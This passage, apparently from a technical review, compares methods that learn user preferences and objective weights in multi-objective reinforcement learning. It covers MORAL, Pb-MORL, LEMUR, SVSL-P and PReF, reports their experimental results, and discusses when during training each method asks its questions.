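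Yang and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and treated the weights as the only unknown. Their system starts with a guess, tries weight vectors near it, observes one overall score per episode, and moves the guess towards the weights that scored well. On the fruit tree, it put between 75% and 96% of the weight on the right nutrient within 15 episodes. In the Mario game, the right objective had the largest weight in only three of five tasks, even after 100 episodes. When the hidden goal was to eliminate enemies, the system put 39% of the weight on collecting coins and 23% on enemies.

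In both tests the scores came from the program. A human user would have to rate every episode with a number, which people find harder than comparing two outcomes.

Hwang and colleagues did collect answers from people. They trained one object-finding policy for 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses, using eight graphics cards. They then froze the policy and tried several ways of inferring the weights for five everyday scenarios, such as searching at midnight without waking a child. Users could steer the robot themselves, compare recordings of its runs, or write an instruction that ChatGPT turned into weights. In some comparisons, users judged groups of runs, where all the runs in a group used the same weights.

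The first results column below shows how closely the inferred weights matched those chosen by human experts, where 1 means the two sets of weights are proportional. The last column shows how often people preferred the run made for a scenario to one made for a different scenario. Random guessing would give 50%.

| What the user provides | Runs to watch | Match with experts' weights | Preferred by people |
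|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | None | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 100 | 0.36 | 55% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 100 | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 100 | 0.86 | 59% |
| One written instruction | None | 0.61 | 60% |

The match is less impressive when compared with equal weights. If the experts put 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the other four, as in several of the paper's worked examples, giving all five the same weight would score 0.71, as much as the demonstration and more than the written instruction. Fifty comparisons of single runs scored far below 0.71. They produced the most lopsided weights of any method, so they probably put almost all the weight on one objective, and often on the wrong one. It took 500 such comparisons to reach 0.90.

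Comparing groups of runs makes the differences clearer, because chance affects a single run more than a group. It also reduces the number of answers the user has to give, but not the time spent watching, since all three kinds of comparison in the table require 100 runs.

Even with the best method, people chose correctly only 65% of the time. Similarities between scenarios explain only part of the shortfall. A robot in a hurry and one with a low battery should both take a short route, and an owner who has just moved in and one who has rearranged the furniture both want a thorough look around, so nobody could reliably tell the runs in either pair apart. But if people guessed on those two pairs and were right about the other eight, they would still score 90%. The experiment shows that people can steer a finished policy with 25 answers, though not yet very precisely.

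Language models have produced somewhat better results with fewer answers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe a system called PReF. It first learns a small set of scoring functions, which rate a response on qualities such as formality or length. A user's overall score is a weighted sum of these, so a new user only has to supply the weights. PReF shows the user pairs of responses, chooses each pair to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible, and fits the weights to the answers. It then steers the model towards responses with a high personal score, without retraining it. (*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposed the same structure at about the same time.)

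In the main test with people, 28 volunteers each compared 15 pairs of responses so that the system could learn their weights. They then compared 15 more pairs, each containing a response from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and a version of it adapted to the volunteer. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), even though the scoring functions came entirely from simulated users, each with two preferences from a short list. A volunteer who cared about something outside that list could not have expressed it through the weights.

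In experiments with simulated users, later answers added less than earlier ones. The adapted responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Choosing the questions also helped, since 15 chosen pairs were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared these answers with descriptions people had written beforehand of how they wanted a model to behave. Responses based on the descriptions beat ordinary ones 62% of the time, while PReF reached 77% after five comparisons. Language models judged the responses in place of the users, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, the results support the view that people reveal more by reacting to actual results than by stating their wishes beforehand. The test doesn't compare asking after training with asking during it.

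### What a coverage score hides

Most evidence for preference-conditioned policies consists of scores for the whole front, which can be good even when a particular user gets a poor policy. The most common score is hypervolume, the size of the region that the front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. For the running robot, with (0, 0) as the reference point, the four good gaits dominate an area of 47. If the network fails to learn the sprint, the area falls by only 6%, to 44.

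Researchers also report expected utility, the average utility across users with many different weights. If the speed weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, losing the sprint lowers this average from 7.2 to 6.6, or by 8%. But for a user with a speed weight of 0.9, utility falls from 8.2 to 6, or by 27%.

A change to the method can also affect one score much more than the other. On the simulated cheetah, reusing experience under other weights reduced hypervolume by 31% but average utility by only 1%. Shianifar and colleagues explain that the original method reached further towards the extreme of one objective. Most users wouldn't notice the difference, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wanted that extreme.

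Kubo and colleagues' policy shows the same gap between coverage and utility. They compared six methods on eight tasks with a limited choice of actions, training each for two million steps. Their method ranked first on hypervolume with an average rank of 1.75, well ahead of a simpler version of it, which came second at 3.00. It also ranked first on expected utility, but its average of 3.12 was well within the margin of error of the runner-up's 3.38. If all six methods were equally good, each would average 3.5. Denser coverage of the front therefore brought the average user little measurable benefit.

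Someone deciding when to ask would learn more from the loss at each weight vector, compared with a specialist that had the same amount of training. The largest of these losses would show how much worse the shared policy can be for a single user, which neither of the usual scores shows.

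## Objectives that are themselves learned from people

In nearly all the systems so far, a program could measure each objective, such as a robot's speed or the length of a route, and only the trade-off was unknown. But nobody has a formula for whether a car ride feels comfortable or a robot lifts a patient gently. A system has to learn such objectives from people before it can balance them, so its designers have to decide both when to ask what the objectives are and when to ask how much each one matters.

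A question about an objective can look almost the same as a question about a trade-off between objectives. Both may show a person two recordings of a robot lifting a patient. "Which lift was gentler?" is about an objective, and most people who understand the word should give similar answers. "Which lift would you rather have?" is about a trade-off, such as gentleness against speed, and the answer depends on the user. Answers about objectives can therefore be reused for many users, but each user has to supply their own trade-off.

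### Why overall preferences are not enough

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that, in their model, asking only the second kind of question is not enough to work out the objectives, even when people can give more informative answers than usual. A person comparing two runs may say that one is better, that they are equal, or that they can't be compared because each is better in some respect.

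In the model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum and spread of the differences between the runs. The running robot's sprint gains 3 points of speed over its trot and loses 5 of energy, a difference of (3, −5). A difference of (−5, 3) has the same sum and spread, so it gives each answer the same probability. With two objectives, the system can therefore learn that there is a conflict but not which objective is speed. It also can't learn the size of the conflict, because a larger conflict and a less sensitive person produce the same answers.

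With three or more objectives, the learned ones may be mixtures of the real ones. A difference of (2, −1, −1) has the same sum and spread as (1.73, −1.73, 0), although the first involves a loss on two objectives and the second on only one. The policy that weights all objectives equally is still correct, because it depends only on their sum. But a user who later raises what looks like the weight on speed might also be changing the weights on energy and noise. To offer a meaningful choice, the system needs some information about the separate objectives, such as demonstrations or questions that name them.

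### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning; Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) was an early method that learned the objectives and the trade-off between them separately. It learned the objectives from demonstrations before the main training and the trade-off from comparisons during that training.

For each set of demonstrations, MORAL trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that imitates the demonstrator. The other learns to tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's, while the policy learns to make that harder. This second network contains a score for every action in every situation, and the score becomes one entry of the reward vector $\mathbf{r}$. If one person demonstrates helping people and another demonstrates cleaning, MORAL learns two rewards. The designer can also add a known reward, such as one point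 for every parcel delivered.

MORAL then freezes the rewards and starts with a distribution over weight vectors. It trains a policy on the average of that distribution, shows the user two of the policy's recent runs, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, and updates the distribution with Bayes' rule. The update assumes that the user prefers the first run with probability

$$p(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(\tau_i))}{\exp(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(\tau_i)) + \exp(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(\tau_j))},$$

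where $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is the total reward vector of a run. A difference of 1 in weighted reward gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If the learned rewards were very large, a single answer could therefore rule out most weight vectors. MORAL prevents this by dividing each reward by the total that its imitating policy earns. It also looks for pairs on which the remaining weight vectors disagree about evenly.

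Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds with simulated users. In the first, six people are lost in a burning building, and the agent has 75 steps to lead them out and use a fire extinguisher. The agent earns a known reward for time at the extinguisher, while MORAL used 50 demonstrations to learn the value of saving people. The user preferred runs that saved more people, and considered the fire only when two runs saved the same number. The user answered 25 questions over 6 million training steps. After ten questions, the agent consistently saved everyone, but it spent less time on the fire than after all 25.

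They compared it with an earlier method that learns one overall reward from comparisons alone:

| Method | Questions | People saved (of 6) | Steps spent on the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| One reward from comparisons | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The table shows how few questions are needed to learn the trade-off once the objectives are available. MORAL only had to find two weights, while the other method had to learn an entire reward function. But MORAL also had the demonstrations and the known reward for fighting the fire, so the table doesn't show that it needs forty times less human effort.

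In the second grid world, the agent delivers parcels, helps people and cleans tiles while trying not to step on vases. One set of demonstrations showed helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided the vases. The simulated users wanted different ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning. With 25 questions spread over 8 million steps, most of the resulting policies came close to the requested ratio. Asking 50 random questions gave a worse match than asking the 25 that MORAL chose. The match also became much worse when 10% of the answers were random.

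The rewards learned from demonstrations limit what later questions about trade-offs can change. In a separate test, Peschl and colleagues trained MORAL on the two demonstrated rewards alone, with a user who always preferred the run that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both rewards penalised breaking them and so no weighting of the two could favour it. This protects against a malicious user, but it would also thwart a user with a good reason to want something that none of the demonstrators showed.

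MORAL collects preferences about the trade-off during training, but its design doesn't require this. Its rewards are already fixed by then, so a designer could train a preference-conditioned policy on them and ask the same 25 questions afterwards. Peschl and colleagues didn't test this. They ran MORAL separately for each set of preferences, so one shared policy might have taken much less training in total.

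### Comparisons under stated weights

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) introduces Pb-MORL, which is unrelated to Li and Guo's PBMORL despite the similar name. Pb-MORL uses almost the same formula as MORAL, but it specifies the weights in every question and learns the rewards from the answers, whereas MORAL starts with known rewards and looks for the weights.

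Suppose a person compares the sprint with the trot. If the stated weight on speed is 0.5, they should choose the trot, which is worth 6 against the sprint's 5. If the weight is 0.7, they should choose the sprint, which is worth 6.6. The first answer means that the sprint loses more on energy than it gains on speed, and the second means that the loss is less than 2.33 times the gain. The real ratio is 5 to 3, or about 1.67. Questions with other weights would narrow the range further.

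These answers describe the objectives, not what the person wants. Pb-MORL uses them to train a preference-conditioned policy, and the user gives that policy a weight vector after training. The answers are collected during training because a reward model trained on too few comparisons would mislead the policy. At regular intervals, the system collects answers about recent behaviour, updates the reward model and re-estimates all the rewards in its memory.

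In the experiments, a program answered the questions by calculating the weighted total of the true rewards. A person would find this much harder, because weighting comfort at 70% and speed at 30% requires knowing how much comfort equals one unit of speed, and comfort has no units until the system has learned it. Asking about one objective at a time avoids this problem. Mu and colleagues proved that, with a perfect teacher whose judgments never change, such questions are enough to identify the whole front, including any concave parts.

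They also require far more answers than one person could give. Each session compares 300 pairs under each of ten weight vectors, which requires 3,000 answers. At four seconds per answer, a single session takes more than three hours, and the system runs repeated sessions.

With this much feedback, Pb-MORL roughly matched the average utility of the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards on three standard tasks, though it covered less of the front in a task where rewards are rare. It did better than that algorithm on two other tasks, managing an energy store and driving on a three-lane highway. The teacher calculated its answers from the true rewards, so the answers contained no additional information, and the learned rewards were probably easier to train on. Mu and colleagues suggest instead that preferences are a more flexible guide than rewards.

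### One reward model for each teacher

Pb-MORL assumes that all the answers are consistent, as if they came from one teacher. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) allows several teachers with conflicting wishes and learns a separate reward model for each. Each objective is therefore one teacher's satisfaction, and the trade-off is between people.

Training starts with a seeding phase of 50,000 to 100,000 steps, which produces varied behaviour by rewarding the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. In each query, a teacher compares two 50-step clips of this behaviour. The system updates that teacher's reward model and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience. It then continues training six policies, each with different weights on the teachers, until the next round of queries.

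LEMUR does not collect judgements of how important one teacher is compared with another. It spreads the six policies over the possible trade-offs and returns them all. Questions during training therefore cover only the objectives, and the people concerned settle the trade-off afterwards by choosing from the finished set.

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks with two scripted teachers. Pb-MORL, with all the teachers' answers pooled, was its closest rival. In the table, a higher hypervolume means better coverage of the front:

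| Task | What the teachers disagree about | LEMUR's hypervolume | Pb-MORL's hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Which engine should save fuel | 11,000 | 10,900 |
| Hopper | Speed or jumping height | 3.67 million | 2.27 million |
| Cheetah | Speed or energy use | 48.6 million | 49.0 million |
| Robot arm closing a drawer | Progress or low effort | 2.40 million | 3.03 million |

LEMUR was clearly better only on the hopper, and the other differences were within the variation between runs. Separate reward models also helped most on the hopper, where the correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.95 for LEMUR and 0.51 for Pb-MORL. On the cheetah, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70.

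LEMUR did much better than two single policies, one trained on the average of the teachers' learned rewards and the other on a reward learned from all their answers together. Adikari and colleagues conclude that combining conflicting feedback harms training. That is doubtful for the cheetah, where one teacher gives speed a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. A policy trained on the average would use 0.5, which should suit both almost equally well, yet it hardly improved. LEMUR's advantage more likely comes from a shared memory that lets its six policies learn from one another's experience. Removing this memory did more damage than removing the seeding phase or the recalculation of rewards.

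By default, each teacher in the cheetah task answered 3,900 questions, but 260 were enough to learn adequate policies. Adikari and colleagues also acted as teachers. One wanted fast running and the other wanted calm, low-effort movement, and each gave 200 answers in less than half an hour. At that pace, 260 answers would take up to 40 minutes and 3,900 nearly ten hours. LEMUR found a gait that balanced the two preferences. However, this small test had no numerical score, and the teachers already knew how the method worked.

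In the main experiments, LEMUR also used information about its scripted teachers that would not be available for real ones. The system varied the stated weights slightly from question to question, as in Pb-MORL, and used each teacher's usual weights to calculate their reward. Without this information, it still learned good compromises on the cheetah, though with somewhat lower returns.

All the clips in LEMUR's questions come from the seeding phase, so the questions don't depend on how training is going. The teachers could have answered every question before policy training began, which would have given the policies a stable reward from the start. Spreading out the sessions lets training begin sooner, and a designer could stop asking once the policies are good enough. But it doesn't give the teachers new behaviour to judge, so LEMUR's results are not evidence that questions about objectives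 work better during training.

### Should the objectives be finished before training?

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. In its method, SVSL-P, each person says which of two runs better serves each value, such as safety or comfort, and which they prefer overall. The answers about single values train a reward model that everyone shares, because the method assumes that people largely agree on what the values mean. The overall preferences determine the weights, and the system groups people whose weights are similar.

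SVSL-P first learns from a fixed set of comparisons. It then trains a preference-conditioned policy and keeps asking about that policy's recent runs, updating the rewards, the weights and the groups each time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared it with a version that learned only from the fixed set and then trained policies on the frozen rewards. In one task, simulated firefighters had to balance professional practice with saving lives at all costs. In the other, a car had to balance reaching its destination with safety and comfort. Averaged over ten runs, the results were:

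| | Rewards fixed before training | Questions continued during training |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, agreement with people's overall preferences | 91.5% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters, largest loss of utility | 45.1 | 0.1 |
| Car, agreement with people's overall preferences | 77.1% | 90.8% |
| Car, largest loss of utility | 14.8 | 1.2 |

In the firefighter task, the frozen reward models predicted more than nine out of ten unseen comparisons correctly, yet the policies trained on them were useless. The test comparisons came from the same kinds of runs as the fixed set, mostly runs by well-trained agents and some by random ones. A policy in training also does things that neither kind of agent does, and training pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour scored highly by mistake. Asking about the policy's own behaviour can correct those mistakes, but a larger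 set of old recordings might not include the behaviour that reveals them.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because SVSL-P started with the same fixed set and then received more answers. Some of its advantage may come from the number of answers rather than their timing. The people were also simulated. Still, this is the best evidence here for asking about objectives during training, provided that the questions show current behaviour.

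Peschl and colleagues had a similar problem with frozen rewards: training a new policy on rewards from demonstrations worked less well than the original imitation. This suggests that those rewards are reliable mainly for behaviour similar to the imitating policy's. When Adikari and colleagues ran MORAL on the hopper, its returns rose until the middle of training and then fell. They attribute the fall to the frozen rewards, but MORAL also trains one policy while LEMUR trains six, so the cause isn't clear from this run.

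The four methods have settled the two timings differently:

| Method | Learning the objectives | Finding the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| MORAL | Before the main training, from demonstrations | During training, from overall comparisons |
| Pb-MORL | During training, from comparisons under stated weights | After training, when the user names the weights |
| LEMUR | During training, from each teacher's comparisons | After training, when people choose a policy |
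| SVSL-P | Before and during training, from questions about each value | Before and during training, from overall comparisons |

None of the experiments kept the questions about objectives the same and changed only the timing of the questions about the trade-off. The argument for settling the trade-off later therefore depends on how changes in the rewards affect earlier answers.

### When the rewards change during training

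A preference between two return vectors stays valid as the policies improve. But while the system is still learning the rewards, the vectors for the same recorded robot movements can change.

Suppose the system learns the running robot's second objective, smoothness, from people. An early reward model scores the trot at (6, 6) and the sprint at (9, 1). The user prefers the trot, so the weight on speed is at most 0.625, and the system settles on 0.5. After more answers about smoothness, the model raises the sprint's smoothness score from 1 to 4. At a weight of 0.5, the sprint now scores 6.5 and the trot 6, so the system would choose the gait that the user rejected.

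The user's answer is still correct, but with the new scores it means that the weight on speed is at most 0.4. The system should therefore keep the recordings and the answers, and recalculate the weights whenever the reward model changes. SVSL-P does this by storing the comparisons and refitting both the rewards and the weights to them. MORAL avoids the problem by freezing its rewards, while LEMUR and Pb-MORL don't estimate a user's weights.

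Relabelling, the recalculation of stored rewards, solves the same problem for the agent's experience. If the old reward model scored a stored stride as rough and the new one scores it as fairly smooth, the policy should learn from the new score. When Adikari and colleagues switched relabelling off on the cheetah, returns fell only modestly. The effect could be larger in a system that asks users about new situations as the policy reaches them, because its reward model may change more.

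However, relabelling can't restore a policy that the system has stopped training. If an interleaved method had dropped the sprint when its smoothness score was 1, the corrected memory would reveal the mistake, but the robot would still have to learn to sprint. Learned objectives therefore make pruning riskier, because an error in the reward model can also make a good trade-off look poor. A shared policy reduces this risk.

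People's understanding of an objective may change too. Someone who has watched a robot for an hour may have a clearer idea of what they mean by smooth movement and disagree with their own early answers. Relabelling would then spread the outdated judgment through the whole memory. Mu and colleagues assume that preferences stay constant, and the scripted teachers in these experiments use criteria that never change. A system for real people could repeat a few early questions later and give the old answers less weight if the new ones differ.

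Postponing questions about the trade-off adds little work for the user. MORAL needed only 25 answers to find the weights in its grid worlds, while LEMUR needed hundreds or thousands from its teachers to learn the objectives. The system can ask experts or volunteers the many questions about objectives during training, then ask each user the few questions about the trade-off once the reward models have stopped changing.
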